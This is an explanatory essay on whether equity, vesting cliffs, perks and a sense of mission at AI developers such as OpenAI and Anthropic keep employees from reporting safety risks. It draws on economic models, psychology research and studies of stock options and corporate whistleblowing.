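# Do perks, equity and a sense of mission keep employees from reporting risks?

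## Speaking up, staying silent, and how AI developers pay their staff

Companies that build advanced AI systems use more than salary to compete for a small pool of researchers and engineers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, offer company shares that staff earn over time, generous benefits and a cause that many employees believe in. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI offer these in varying mixtures. A common worry is that people with so much to lose, or so much faith in their employer, will keep quiet when they see something dangerous. But committed employees may also speak up because they care what the company does, and rich ones may do so because they can afford to lose the job.

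The answer matters because employees often see a danger before regulators or the public can. An engineer who runs a safety test knows the same day if somebody cut it short, but outsiders find out only if the company or an employee discloses it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argued that AI companies still have sole control over what the public hears about their internal safety incidents. If so, outsiders have almost no independent information about those incidents when employees stay silent.

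### One worry and where it can end

Ines is a hypothetical employee who tests new models at an AI developer. Her team planned to spend three weeks checking whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon. Management brings the release forward, the team gets four days, and Ines thinks the results are close to worthless.

She might grumble to a colleague or go to her team lead. Both are *voice*, which means choosing to tell someone at work about a problem. If she takes the matter to a manager, a hotline, the company's lawyers or the board, she has made an *internal report*. If she goes to a regulator, a legislator, the press or the public, she has made an *external report*, which is whistleblowing in the narrow sense. Resigning, with or without an explanation, is *exit*. If she signs off the test and keeps her concern to herself, that is *silence*.

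One person can do several of these in turn. Ines could warn her manager in March, resign in May and talk to a journalist in June. She could also leave with a friendly farewell message and never mention the test. To outsiders, her departure would then look like a move for better pay.

Ines may also say nothing because she never becomes worried. Perhaps nobody told her about the original three weeks, or she looked at the shortened test and honestly judged it good enough. This is easy to mistake for silence, but she would have no concern to withhold.

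### How equity works

*Equity* is pay in the form of company shares, or of rights whose value depends on the share price. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price the company sets now. An employee with an option to buy at $3 gains $80 if the share price reaches $83, and nothing if it never rises above $3. Restricted shares, usually granted as "restricted stock units", are shares the company promises to give an employee on a later date if they still work there. The employee doesn't have to buy them, so they keep some value even if the share price falls.

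Employees come to own both kinds over time, on a *vesting* schedule that typically runs for four years at American technology companies. Many schedules begin with a *cliff*, a period during which anyone who leaves gets none of the equity.

Suppose Ines received 48,000 restricted stock units when she joined, worth $1.2 million at $25 a share. A thousand units vest each month, but a one-year cliff holds back the first 12,000 until her first anniversary. The table shows what she keeps and forfeits if she leaves at various points, with a six-month cliff for comparison. The last column assumes the share price has tripled.

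| Ines leaves after | Units kept, one-year cliff | Units kept, six-month cliff | Units forfeited, one-year cliff | Forfeited value at $25 | Forfeited value at $75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 0 | 0 | 48,000 | $1,200,000 | $3,600,000 |
| 11 months | 0 | 11,000 | 48,000 | $1,200,000 | $3,600,000 |
| 12 months | 12,000 | 12,000 | 36,000 | $900,000 | $2,700,000 |
| 30 months | 30,000 | 30,000 | 18,000 | $450,000 | $1,350,000 |
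| 48 months | 48,000 | 48,000 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

Ines earns $25,000 in shares, at the original price, in an ordinary month and $300,000 in the twelfth. If a worry comes up in month eleven, leaving or being dismissed over it would cost her that $300,000. Growth in the share price also makes leaving more expensive. After two and a half years at a company whose shares have tripled, her unvested units are worth more than the whole grant was when she signed. Pay that employees lose if they leave or are dismissed is usually called *golden handcuffs*.

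The forfeited sums somewhat overstate her loss, because she would have to work another eighteen months to earn those last 18,000 units, and a different employer would also pay her for that time. Leaving costs her the difference in pay between the two jobs. That difference is largest when the price has risen a lot, because a new employer makes its grant at today's price rather than the price of two years ago.

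An employee stops vesting if she is dismissed, just as she does if she resigns, so unvested equity can discourage her from reporting a risk as well as from leaving. She normally keeps her vested shares, although until 2024 OpenAI's exit contracts put even those at risk. The value of vested shares still depends on how the company does, and she may have to hold them for years because a private company's shares have no open market. Staff usually sell when the company arranges a *tender offer*, in which investors or the company buy shares from employees at a set price and under set conditions. After a stock-market listing, a *lock-up* commonly bars employees from selling for some months.

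### What the developers offer

Competition for talent in 2025 drove pay packages for the most elite AI researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). These researchers also won favourable vesting schedules and wide freedom to post their opinions on X. Curi argues that their scarcity gives them leverage over their own executives, which they have used in public, including through petitions. Because scarcity both raises their pay and makes it safer for them to speak, a simple comparison of their outspokenness with that of ordinary staff would reveal little about the effect of the money.

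OpenAI was still private in autumn 2026, and its staff have sold shares through tender offers. In October 2025, about 600 people sold $6.6 billion of stock, according to *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), a Chinese business report by 36氪. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the other 525 averaged about $8.3 million. Sellers had to have held their shares for two years. 36氪 interprets the sale partly as a defence against Meta, which was offering OpenAI's researchers enormous sums to move there. In *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд*, the Russian journalist Сарычева reported a later $7 billion sale that valued the company at $852 billion, and said OpenAI's listing might be delayed to 2027.

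OpenAI's newer staff are in a different position. 量子位's *OpenAI前员工刚跑路就喊话* (2026) describes a researcher who left after about eight months with roughly $700,000 in OpenAI equity that he could not yet sell. Evidently he did not have to stay a full year before any of it vested. He urged his former colleagues to sell in the next tender offer rather than wait for a listing, because he thought the valuation was more likely to halve than to double.

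Anthropic's vesting cliff is six months, according to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned over safety after four months with nothing vested (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). Anthropic has also bought shares back from staff. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes an early buyback, when investors valued the company at $61.5 billion. Staff with at least two years' service could sell up to a fifth of their shares, capped at $2 million. By June 2026, staff of OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion through tender offers, according to Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*.

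Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share and closed that day at $97.17. Employees held about 1.8 billion options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards, according to company registration forms cited in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). At $83 a share, the options were worth roughly $144 billion after the cost of buying the shares, and the other awards about $91 billion. The total is close to the $232 billion given in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). Cameron also cites outside estimates, based on a model rather than account records, that nearly all of the roughly 5,300 employees became millionaires on paper, that up to 2,800 hold more than $10 million, and that about 600 hold more than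 $100 million.

Cameron's totals do not separate shares that staff already own from shares still to vest, and that split matters more here than the total. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, according to GTMnow (2026), in *How Startup Equity Works*, so more than four in five of its current staff joined after that. If their grants follow the usual four-year schedule, none has fully vested.

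Employees with vested shares could not sell them freely either. Dina (2026), in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*, reported that staff could sell 10% on the first trading day. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), the company's filing applied that cap to the combined locked-up holdings of current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the first-day allowance at up to 315 million shares. Further releases, which also cover other shareholders, follow on December 15, January 5, January 19 and February 2, with a much larger one after the annual results and the rest over the following year. So in early December 2026, about nine-tenths of the group's holdings were still under lock-up, and their value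 still moved with the share price, which had dropped to $88.30 by the end of the second day.

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have both traded publicly for many years, so their employees can generally sell shares once they vest. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes that xAI belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. SpaceX listed in June 2026, and its staggered lock-up runs until mid-2027, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*.

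Individual grant agreements at all five developers are private, except for those of a few top executives whose awards a listed company has to disclose. Outsiders cannot see what special terms the most sought-after recruits negotiated, or how much a given safety researcher would forfeit by leaving next month, which is the figure a study of why employees stay silent would most need.

*Perks* are benefits beyond pay and equity, such as meals, travel, leave and a comfortable office. The freedom to post on X that Curi describes is an unusual perk because it allows employees to speak. Donation matching is a perk that involves both money and mission. In 2022 Anthropic's job board advertised that the company would match employees' donations of equity three to one, on up to half of a grant. For people who joined from 2025, it appears to have cut the match to one to one, on up to a quarter of a grant.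 An employee who has pledged shares to charity has a reason besides personal wealth to care about the share price.

The mission is most explicit at Anthropic, a *mission-driven workplace*, meaning that staff join and stay partly for its stated social purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to list its shares, gives its legal purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", which it must balance against shareholders' financial interests. Employees other than the founders also receive a class of share that lets them vote on a few matters but entitles them to no money. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Former employees told Nolan that the company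 had at times struggled to keep this culture as it grew. Recent recruits may therefore not share the founders' sense of mission, so a finding about employees who do would not necessarily apply to all 5,300.

### What "suppress" has to mean

The claim that perks, equity and a sense of mission suppress reporting needs to be defined so that evidence could contradict it. The useful definition is that people with the same concern make fewer reports than they would under other terms of employment.

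The number of reports alone cannot show whether perks, equity and a sense of mission keep employees from reporting risks, because it also depends on how many employees have concerns. Suppose two developers have 1,000 employees each. At the first, 50 people have a safety concern and 20 report it. At the second, which pays far more in shares, 100 people have a concern and 25 report it. The second company has more reports, but only a quarter of its worried employees spoke up, compared with two-fifths at the first. If instead only ten people at the second company had noticed anything and four had reported it, its reporting rate would match the first company's. The shares would not have silenced anyone, though they might have made people less inclined to look for risks. That would also be a serious problem, but hotlines and legal protection for whistleblowers would do little about it, because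 they help only people who already have something to report.

"Other terms" also needs a definition. Researchers could compare Ines with $1.2 million in unvested shares to Ines with the same money in monthly cash, or to Ines with half the money. The first comparison isolates the effect of tying the money to staying, while the second mixes it with the effect of being well paid. Researchers can't observe Ines under both contracts, so they have to find groups that differ in their terms and in little else. This is hard when people choose their employers partly for the pay and the cause.

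Studies also have to specify which kind of reporting they measure. A large unvested grant could make Ines less willing to call a journalist but more willing to press her manager, because she wants the company to fix the problem before it becomes public. A study would then find that the grant suppressed or encouraged reporting depending on whether it counted only calls to journalists or only complaints to managers.

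## Why good pay and commitment could silence staff, or make them speak

Unvested equity gives well-paid staff an obvious reason to keep quiet, but how much they are likely to lose by speaking up depends heavily on whether they report a risk to a manager or to a journalist.

### What a report could cost

The expected cost of a report is the sum of the possible losses, each weighted by its likelihood:

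> expected cost = chance of dismissal × (unvested equity + pay premium over the next-best job) + expected fall in share price × value of shares held

An employee reports when the good she expects to do is worth more to her than this cost.

Suppose Ines, whose three-week safety test shrank to four days, has worked at the company for 29 months. At about $104 a share, she has roughly $2.0 million in unvested shares and $3.0 million in vested ones. The job also pays $0.9 million more than her next-best offer over the years she had planned to stay. That difference includes salaries and future grants but not the shares the company has already promised her. These figures and the percentages in the table are invented.

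| What Ines does | Chance she loses the job | Expected loss from that | Fall in share price | Loss on shares held | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report | 5% | $0.145m | 0% | $0 | $0.145m |
| External report | 60% | $1.74m | 3% | $0.09m | $1.83m |
| Resignation | 100% | $2.9m | 0% | $0 | $2.9m |

Suppose Ines would give up $500,000 of her own money to have the test done properly, and thinks a complaint to her manager has a 30% chance of achieving that. The complaint is worth $150,000 to her, slightly more than it would cost her, so she makes it. If her unvested shares were worth twice as much, the cost would rise to $245,000 and she would keep quiet. She wouldn't call a journalist in either case, even if she were certain it would work.

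Resigning costs her the most because she would certainly lose the job, though the cost falls as more of her shares vest. Resigning to go public would cost even more, $2.99 million, because the shares she kept would also lose 3% of their value. But if she is going to leave anyway, she has a strong financial reason to wait until she has left before going public. She would then have no job to lose, and going public would cost her only the $90,000 fall in the value of her shares, unless her exit contract puts the shares themselves at risk. Former staff might therefore issue more public warnings than current staff even if they are no braver or better informed.

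For Ines, the fall in the share price makes up only a twentieth of the cost of an external report. It would matter far more to the Anthropic employees who, by the estimates Cameron cites, hold more than $100 million, because the same 3% fall would cost each of them at least $3 million.

The formula leaves out some costs. *Retaliation*, which means any harm done to someone because they reported, includes demotion and exclusion from projects as well as dismissal, so an internal report could cost Ines more than $145,000. Her decision also depends on how likely she thinks dismissal is. If she saw the last person who complained lose their job, she may put the chance well above 5%.

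### Money an employee already has

Losing a given sum hurts a rich person less than a poor one. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, which treats equal percentage losses as equally painful. Losing $1.4 million from a fortune of $2 million lowers utility by ln(2.0/0.6) = 1.20 units. Losing the same sum from $10 million lowers it by ln(10/8.6) = 0.15 units, an eighth as much. The units have no meaning of their own, but for comparison, losing half of any fortune lowers utility by 0.69 units.

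Past pay can therefore make it easier to speak, while pay still to come makes it harder. A generous employer increases both. An employee's freedom to speak depends on how much she could lose relative to what she owns. Someone who has $10 million and stands to lose $7 million of it is no freer than someone who has $2 million and stands to lose $1.4 million, because each would lose 70%. After a year, Ines has three unvested shares for every vested one, and after 30 months she has three unvested shares for every five vested ones. Longer-serving staff should then find it easier to speak up, unless the company keeps giving them new grants.

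Wealth frees an employee to report a risk only if the report can't put that wealth in danger. An employee who sold $8 million of shares in a tender offer can live on the money whatever happens to the company. If her $8 million is still in locked-up shares, she can't spend it yet, and what she says could reduce its value. Anthropic's staff were closer to this second case in early December 2026, when most of their shares were still locked up.

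### What an owner gains from a warning

Owning shares can also give Ines a reason to speak. Suppose she sees a 10% chance that the poor test will lead to a scandal that halves the share price. She has $5.0 million in shares altogether, so her expected loss is $250,000. If a complaint to her manager has a 30% chance of preventing the scandal, it saves her $75,000 on average. But complaining also gives her a 5% chance of losing all $2.0 million of her unvested shares, an expected loss of $100,000. On balance, the shares make her slightly less willing to complain.

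If her manager were more receptive, and the complaint had a 50% chance of working, it would save her $125,000 on average, so the shares would make her more willing to complain. Whether the same grant encourages or discourages internal reports could therefore depend on whether managers act on them.

Going public, by contrast, would save her at most $250,000, even if it were certain to prevent the scandal, while her shares would add $1.29 million to the cost of going public.

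Owning shares may not encourage many employees to report risks. Every shareholder benefits when somebody prevents a scandal, but only the person who complains risks her job, so each employee has a reason to leave the complaint to a colleague. Shares also reward employees only for preventing harm that would reduce the share price. If a model helped somebody make a weapon and nobody traced this to the company, the shareholders would lose no money. And an employee who expects to sell shares in next month's tender offer gains if the problem stays hidden until then.

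### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman set out the best-known theory of how customers and members choose between leaving and complaining when an organization gets worse. Leaving is often easy, but managers learn little from it about what went wrong. They learn more from complaints, which Hirschman called "voice", but complaining takes time and effort. Where leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality may leave first, depriving the organization of its best critics.

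Loyalty, which for Hirschman meant attachment to the organization, delays exit. It can also strengthen voice, because people who want to stay have a reason to fix problems. Managers who know these people could still leave take their complaints more seriously, so loyalty is most useful where leaving is possible but unattractive.

Golden handcuffs also keep Ines from leaving, but they don't necessarily make her care about the company. Psychologists call staying out of attachment *affective commitment*, and staying because one would lose too much by leaving *continuance commitment*. Hirschman's loyalty is close to affective commitment, while unvested shares produce continuance commitment. The shares also weaken Ines's position in an argument, because her manager knows she would give up $2.0 million by leaving.

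Hirschman saw that loyalty could fail as well. People who gave up a lot to join have a stake in believing that all is well, so they may be slow to notice a decline, but they may then fight harder to reverse it. He also described members who know their organization harms the public but stay because they think it would do worse without them. Their reason to stay gets stronger as the harm grows. Hirschman had in mind American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but remained in office. A safety researcher at an AI developer could reason the same way for years.

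Later psychologists added a fourth response, neglect, in which people stay but stop trying. *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues, 1988) sorts the four by whether they are active or passive, and by whether they preserve or damage the employee's relationship with the employer. Voice is active and preserves the relationship, exit is active and ends it, and neglect is passive and damages it. Loyalty, defined more narrowly than in Hirschman's work, means waiting quietly and hoping that things improve. Rusbult and colleagues class this as constructive because it keeps the relationship going, but an employee who responds this way to a dangerous model is staying silent about the risk.

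They expected three things to shape the choice: how satisfied people were before the problem arose, what they had invested in the job, and how good their alternatives were. Investments include anything a person would lose by leaving, such as friends at work or unvested retirement funds, which closely resemble unvested shares. They expected people with large investments to speak up more to protect those investments, and people with good alternatives also to speak up more because they had something to fall back on.

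The evidence that investments encourage voice was weak. In one test, 128 students imagined a job in which the supervisor had become erratic. Those who imagined two years in the job scored 6.60 for voice on a nine-point scale, against 6.36 for those who imagined two months, a difference that could be chance. A good outside offer raised the score from 6.21 to 6.75, which probably wasn't chance. Among 473 employees of a communications company, both investments and alternatives were linked to more voice, alternatives more strongly. In a simulated newsroom with 80 students, investments made no overall difference to voice, though they encouraged it more among students who were satisfied with the work. Rusbult and Lowery, in *When Bureaucrats Get the Blues*, found that satisfaction and investment were also linked to more voice among American federal employees.

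None of the three tests in the 1988 paper recorded what employees actually did at work, and the problems in them concerned bad jobs rather than danger to other people. The paper's definition of voice also covers everything from a chat with a supervisor to whistleblowing, although for Ines the costs of these two differ by a factor of more than twelve. Rusbult and colleagues mention golden handcuffs only as a question for later research.

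Their model nonetheless suggests that high pay has two opposing effects. Unvested shares are an investment, which should encourage voice. But if no other employer pays as much, Ines's alternatives are poor, which should discourage it. The people best placed to complain would be those with a lot invested and good offers elsewhere. The elite researchers whom Curi describes fit this description better than most of their colleagues.

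### Perks and the sense of a debt

Perks should hardly matter under the cost formula. If Ines's meals, travel and other benefits are worth $20,000 a year, a 5% chance of losing them for a year is an expected loss of $1,000. If perks silence employees, it is probably because employees feel indebted to the company.

The economist George Akerlof proposed a theory of this kind in *Labor Contracts as Partial Gift Exchange* (1982), drawing on a study of ten young women who recorded customers' payments at an American utility company. The company required 300 entries an hour and only rebuked anyone who fell short, but the women averaged 353. They all earned the same wage however fast they worked, and two had turned down promotion. In the simplest economic model, the faster women would have slowed down, or the company would have demanded more of them.

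Akerlof's explanation was that workers develop feelings for each other and for their employer, and treat the job partly as an exchange of gifts. The company pays more than they could earn elsewhere, and they work harder than they must. The group's customs determine how much is enough. Both sides also feel obliged to reciprocate. Akerlof cites the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who observed that the words for "gift" and "poison" share roots in Germanic languages and in Greek, and connected this with an old belief that harm would come to anyone who failed to repay a gift.

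In Akerlof's account, workers repay the company with effort. This explains silence only if staff also see keeping quiet as repayment. They may do so in a team where good colleagues don't cause trouble, particularly if a report would delay a launch that everyone has worked on for months. But in a team that values careful testing, Ines could repay the company by telling her manager that four days was too short. A call to a journalist would look ungrateful in either team, so perks should discourage external reports more consistently than internal ones.

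Gift exchange may even make staff more combative. A referee suggested to Akerlof that workers paid above the market rate struggle to find an equally good job elsewhere, so when they are unhappy they organize instead of leaving. The sense of debt may also wear off. In the field experiments in *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work* (2006), workers who received a gift put in considerably more effort during their first few hours, whereas staff at an AI developer get free lunch every day for years.

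### How a stake could keep someone from seeing the risk

Ines's shares or her faith in the company might affect whether she believes the test was poor, as well as what she does about it. Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*, or thinking that leans towards a conclusion a person wants to reach.

Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find reasons that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memories for supporting facts and don't notice that a different wish would have led them to different facts. Ines might remember that the previous model passed a much longer test, and that rival companies test less. Both could be true, and together they could convince her that four days of testing was enough. If the model had given her working instructions for a weapon, she would find that much harder to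 explain away. So motivated reasoning should matter most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is after a shortened test.

Kunda also reviewed experiments in which people reasoned more carefully because they expected to have to justify their judgments to others, but only if they learned of this before they saw the evidence. The people in these experiments had no reason to prefer one answer over another, so the results don't show that telling testers in advance that outsiders will question them would have the same effect on someone like Ines, who has $5 million in shares.

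Critics in the 1970s pointed out that people can reach a self-serving conclusion without being swayed by self-interest. If Ines joined the company because she thought it was careful, she would read a doubtful result charitably even if she owned no shares. Researchers can address this problem by assigning stakes at random. The economist Roland Bénabou cites an experiment in which Mayraz (2011) randomly made participants buyers or sellers at a future price and paid them for predicting it accurately. Their predictions still varied with what they stood to gain.

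In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) models mathematically how denial could spread through a group. Everyone in the model works on a joint project and sees the same news about it. If the news is bad, each person can accept it or put it out of mind. Those who put it out of mind can keep looking forward to success, but they also keep working on a project they should abandon.

Whether an employee faces the truth or ignores it depends on what colleagues do. If they press on with a project that is now doing damage, everyone's future gets worse and the truth becomes more painful to face, so each person is more tempted to ignore it too. If the colleagues' misplaced effort still does some good, the truth is easier to bear and denial doesn't spread. This is why optimism can help a start-up with little to lose but endanger a company whose mistakes do great damage.

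Under one condition, the same group could settle into either general realism or general denial, provided its members' taste for hopeful thoughts falls within a certain range:

> (1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

Here *q* is the chance of good news, θ_H and θ_L are the project's value after good and bad news, and 1 − α is the weight of colleagues' work, rather than one's own, in each person's payoff. For a project worth 10 after good news and −5 after bad, with an 80% chance of good news, the left side is 0.2 × 15 = 3. If colleagues' work has a weight of 80%, the right side is 4 and the condition holds. At 30%, the right side is 1.5 and the condition fails. Company shares plausibly increase this weight, because their value depends on what everyone does. Bénabou's model also makes denial more likely when people cannot easily leave and when their leaders are in denial.

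Bénabou cites a study of the American housing bubble by Cheng and colleagues (2012) as real-world support. Mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. They were also slower to sell as prices fell. They probably wouldn't have done this if they had been knowingly hiding a bubble. But people who were already optimistic about housing may have been drawn to that business, so the study can't show that the job caused their optimism.

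A promise not to punish people who report risks can't help employees who have deceived themselves about a problem, but it can protect the few who see it. Bénabou argues that organizations benefit from protecting dissenters in advance, because once bad news arrives, everyone may prefer to ignore the person who brings it.

### Believing in the mission

A sense of mission can silence employees or make them speak. It often involves *organizational identification*, treating the organization's successes and failures as one's own. If Ines identifies with her company, she will see a worthless safety test as partly her own failure and may feel an urgent need to fix it. The mission also gives her an argument that managers can't easily dismiss. If she worked at Anthropic, she could say that the four-day test fell short of the company's own legal purpose.

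But criticism can also feel like betrayal to her and her colleagues. The psychologist Irving Janis, whose 1972 study of disastrous policy decisions made the word "groupthink" familiar, listed belief in the group's own morality among its symptoms, along with self-censorship and pressure on dissenters. Later researchers disputed his account of those decisions. The concern still applies to AI developers, because staff may believe that a less careful company will build the technology first if theirs slows down. Someone who believes this can accept a bad test in order to stay ahead, and think that a newspaper story about it would help the less careful rival.

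Staff who have pledged shares to charity may also worry about what a report would cost the charities. Under Anthropic's older matching scheme, an employee who pledged $1 million in shares could direct $4 million to charity, so a 3% fall in the share price would cost the charities $120,000.

Whether committed employees speak up depends a lot on whether they are loyal to the company or to the cause. If someone who joined to make AI safe decides that the company is no longer helping, the conviction that kept her there becomes a reason to resign or go public. Someone loyal to the company and her colleagues doesn't have that reason. Surveys that measure only how committed employees feel would put both in the same group.

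### What each attraction should do

The table applies only to an employee who has already recognised a risk. If money or faith in the mission has kept her from recognising it, she is unlikely to do any of the three.

| Attraction | Internal report | External report | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested equity | Less likely, unless managers tend to act on complaints | Much less likely | Less likely until the shares vest |
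| Vested shares | More likely if a quiet fix would protect their value | Less likely while she holds them; more likely once she has sold | More likely once she can sell |
| Perks | More or less likely, depending on what colleagues expect | Less likely | Slightly less likely |
| Mission | More likely if colleagues see criticism as serving the cause; less likely if they see it as disloyal | Less likely, unless she thinks the company has abandoned the cause | Less likely at first; more likely if she loses faith in the company |

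## What company records show about stock options, job loss and reporting

In theory, unvested shares make an employee less willing to disclose risks publicly. Accountants and economists have looked for this effect in lawsuits, pay disclosures and safety complaints. Their data show what employees at thousands of companies did when their own money was at stake, though none of the data come from AI developers.

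### Stock options at companies accused of false accounts

In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) studied American companies whose shareholders had accused them of misreporting (publishing false or misleading accounts). They asked whether these companies gave more stock options to rank-and-file employees (everyone below the top executives), and whether whistleblowers were rarer where these employees had more options.

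The researchers found the companies through a Stanford University database of class actions, which are lawsuits that many investors bring together. They drew on 784 cases at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011, with 1,243 company-years of alleged misreporting, according to AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016). They compared these companies with all those in ExecuComp that had not been accused of a violation. ExecuComp is a database of executive pay that mostly covers the S&P 1500 share index. This broad comparison group may differ from the accused companies in size, industry and growth, any of which could affect how many options a company grants.

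Companies don't usually disclose how many options their engineers or bookkeepers receive. Researchers infer the number by subtracting the top executives' options from the company's total, so the "rank and file" in such studies includes some fairly senior managers. Call and colleagues expressed the result as a percentage of the company's shares. At a company with 100 million shares, a grant of 2.49% would be options on 2.49 million shares.

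A case counted as whistleblowing if an employee had taken allegations to a regulator or the press; a complaint to a manager did not count. Only about a tenth of the companies had such a whistleblower, so the comparison between companies with and without one relies on roughly 70 cases. The averages below are the paper's, as quoted by the legal commentator Cydney Posner.

| Companies and period | Options granted to rank-and-file staff, as a share of all company shares |
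|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, during the misreporting | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, after it came to light | 1.67% |
| Companies nobody had accused | 1.62% |
| Accused companies with a whistleblower, during the misreporting | 1.37% |
| Accused companies without a whistleblower, during the misreporting | 2.44% |

The accused companies granted about 15% more options during the misreporting than before it, and over 50% more than companies that were not accused. They cut their grants by a third once the misreporting came to light. Among the accused companies, those without a whistleblower had granted 78% more options than those with one. Their employees held options on 6.14% of the company's shares in total, compared with 3.47% at companies with a whistleblower.

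Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud*, gives the difference between accused and other companies as 14%. That appears to be a mix-up, because 14% is close to the rise over the accused companies' own earlier grants. Call and colleagues must also have used somewhat different sets of companies or years for the two comparisons, because the average for the whole group (2.49%) is higher than the averages for both its parts (2.44% and 1.37%), when it should lie between them.

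Only the comparison between firms with and without whistleblowers is direct evidence on whether options keep employees from reporting. The rise in option grants during misreporting might show what managers wanted, but managers could try to buy employees' silence and fail.

If managers want employees to stay silent, stock options are well suited to that. A company normally sets the purchase price of a new option at the current share price. During a fraud that price is inflated, so an employee who receives options then will gain if the fraud continues and the price keeps rising, but will make nothing if the truth comes out and the shares fall back. Restricted shares give employees a weaker incentive to stay silent because they keep some value when the price falls.

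### Richard Sloan's objections

In a discussion in the same issue of the journal, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". Posner notes that Call and colleagues had used the word "circumstantial" themselves, because they could not observe why any employee reported or kept quiet. Rajgopal was less cautious in the university's announcement of the study. He said that even a small increase in stock-based pay can make employees less likely to report wrongdoing they see.

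Sloan offered two other explanations for the larger grants. A company short of cash has reason both to make its accounts look better than they are and to pay staff in options rather than wages. A company whose false accounts have pushed up its share price can also use the overpriced shares as a cheap form of pay. In either case, grants would rise during the misreporting and fall afterwards, even if nobody in management had thought about whistleblowers.

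Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, used company accounts to test both ideas in a related setting. They studied *earnings management*, the practice of making profits look better than they really are, in 9,508 company-years from 2004 to 2016, most without any allegation of fraud. They found more earnings management when rank-and-file employees held more options, even when they compared each company only with itself in other years. Shortage of cash seemed to explain some of the option grants, but it didn't explain the link with earnings management. They found very little support for the idea about overpriced shares.

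These results weaken Sloan's alternatives without ruling them out for the original study, because Holderness and colleagues did not measure whistleblowing. Their findings still suggest that options affect what happens below board level. The extra earnings management came from business decisions, such as letting customers pay late or producing more goods than the company could sell, rather than from bookkeeping. Overproduction makes the goods a company sells look more profitable because it spreads fixed costs over more items. If a factory costs $1 million a year to run, each item carries $10 of that cost when the factory makes 100,000 items and $5 when it makes 200,000.

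Ordinary staff carry out decisions like these, but they may be following orders. In *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), Holderness and colleagues could not separate what employees started from what executives told them to do. The link between employee equity and earnings management was stronger at companies with fewer employees, where each person has more influence on the share price and colleagues can watch each other more closely. It was weaker at companies with more independent boards.

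Neither of Sloan's explanations directly accounts for the shortage of whistleblowers at companies with large option grants, but differences in how outsiders uncover fraud might. Suppose that options have no effect, and that employees at every company expose 20 of every 100 frauds. Suppose also that companies with many options are fast-growing technology firms, which journalists and investors watch closely.

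| Hypothetical companies | Frauds | Frauds employees expose | Frauds outsiders expose | Share of exposed frauds with a whistleblower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few options, little outside attention | 100 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Many options, much outside attention | 100 | 20 | 60 | 25% |

Researchers who could see only the exposed frauds would find that the rate of whistleblowing was half as high at the companies that granted many options, even though employees there were no less likely to report. Better data on industry, size and press coverage would help rule out this possibility.

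Company culture is harder to rule out as an explanation. According to AthensCEO, Call and colleagues also found that companies with an arrogant culture were more likely both to misreport and to pay staff in shares. Such a culture could easily frighten off whistleblowers by itself.

The size of the difference is also hard to explain by money alone. In a company with 10,000 employees and 100 million shares at $30, staff holding options on 6.14% of the shares instead of 3.47% would each have 267 more options on average. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found that share prices fell by about 20% on average around the day a fraud came to light. That fall would cost the average employee at most about $1,600 on the extra options, which seems too little to determine whether somebody reports a fraud. The options could still matter if they were concentrated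 among the few people who knew about the fraud.

The sums are much larger at an AI developer. By Cameron's figures for Anthropic's listing, a 20% fall from the $83 offer price would have cost employees an average of about $9 million each. But exposing a fraud almost always lowers the share price, because the fraud was holding it up, while a warning about a dangerous model might not. The employees in the 2016 study therefore had much less money at stake than an AI researcher has, but their silence was much more closely tied to the share price.

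To learn what managers intended, researchers would need emails or minutes from the meetings where managers decided on pay, or interviews with the employees who knew. More data on grants would not be enough.

### Whether vesting really holds people in place

The evidence that unvested equity keeps people from leaving is stronger. Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018), in *The Option to Quit*, followed American companies that gave much of their workforce large option grants, which usually vested over three years. During those years, the share of employees leaving annually fell by about 2 percentage points. At a company with 1,000 employees that normally loses 200 a year, that means about 20 fewer departures a year, or 60 over the three years.

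In the fourth year, when most of the options had probably vested, departures rose enough to cancel 87% of the earlier reduction, so most of the employees who had stayed for the options had only delayed leaving. A company with 1,000 employees would lose about 52 more people than usual that year.

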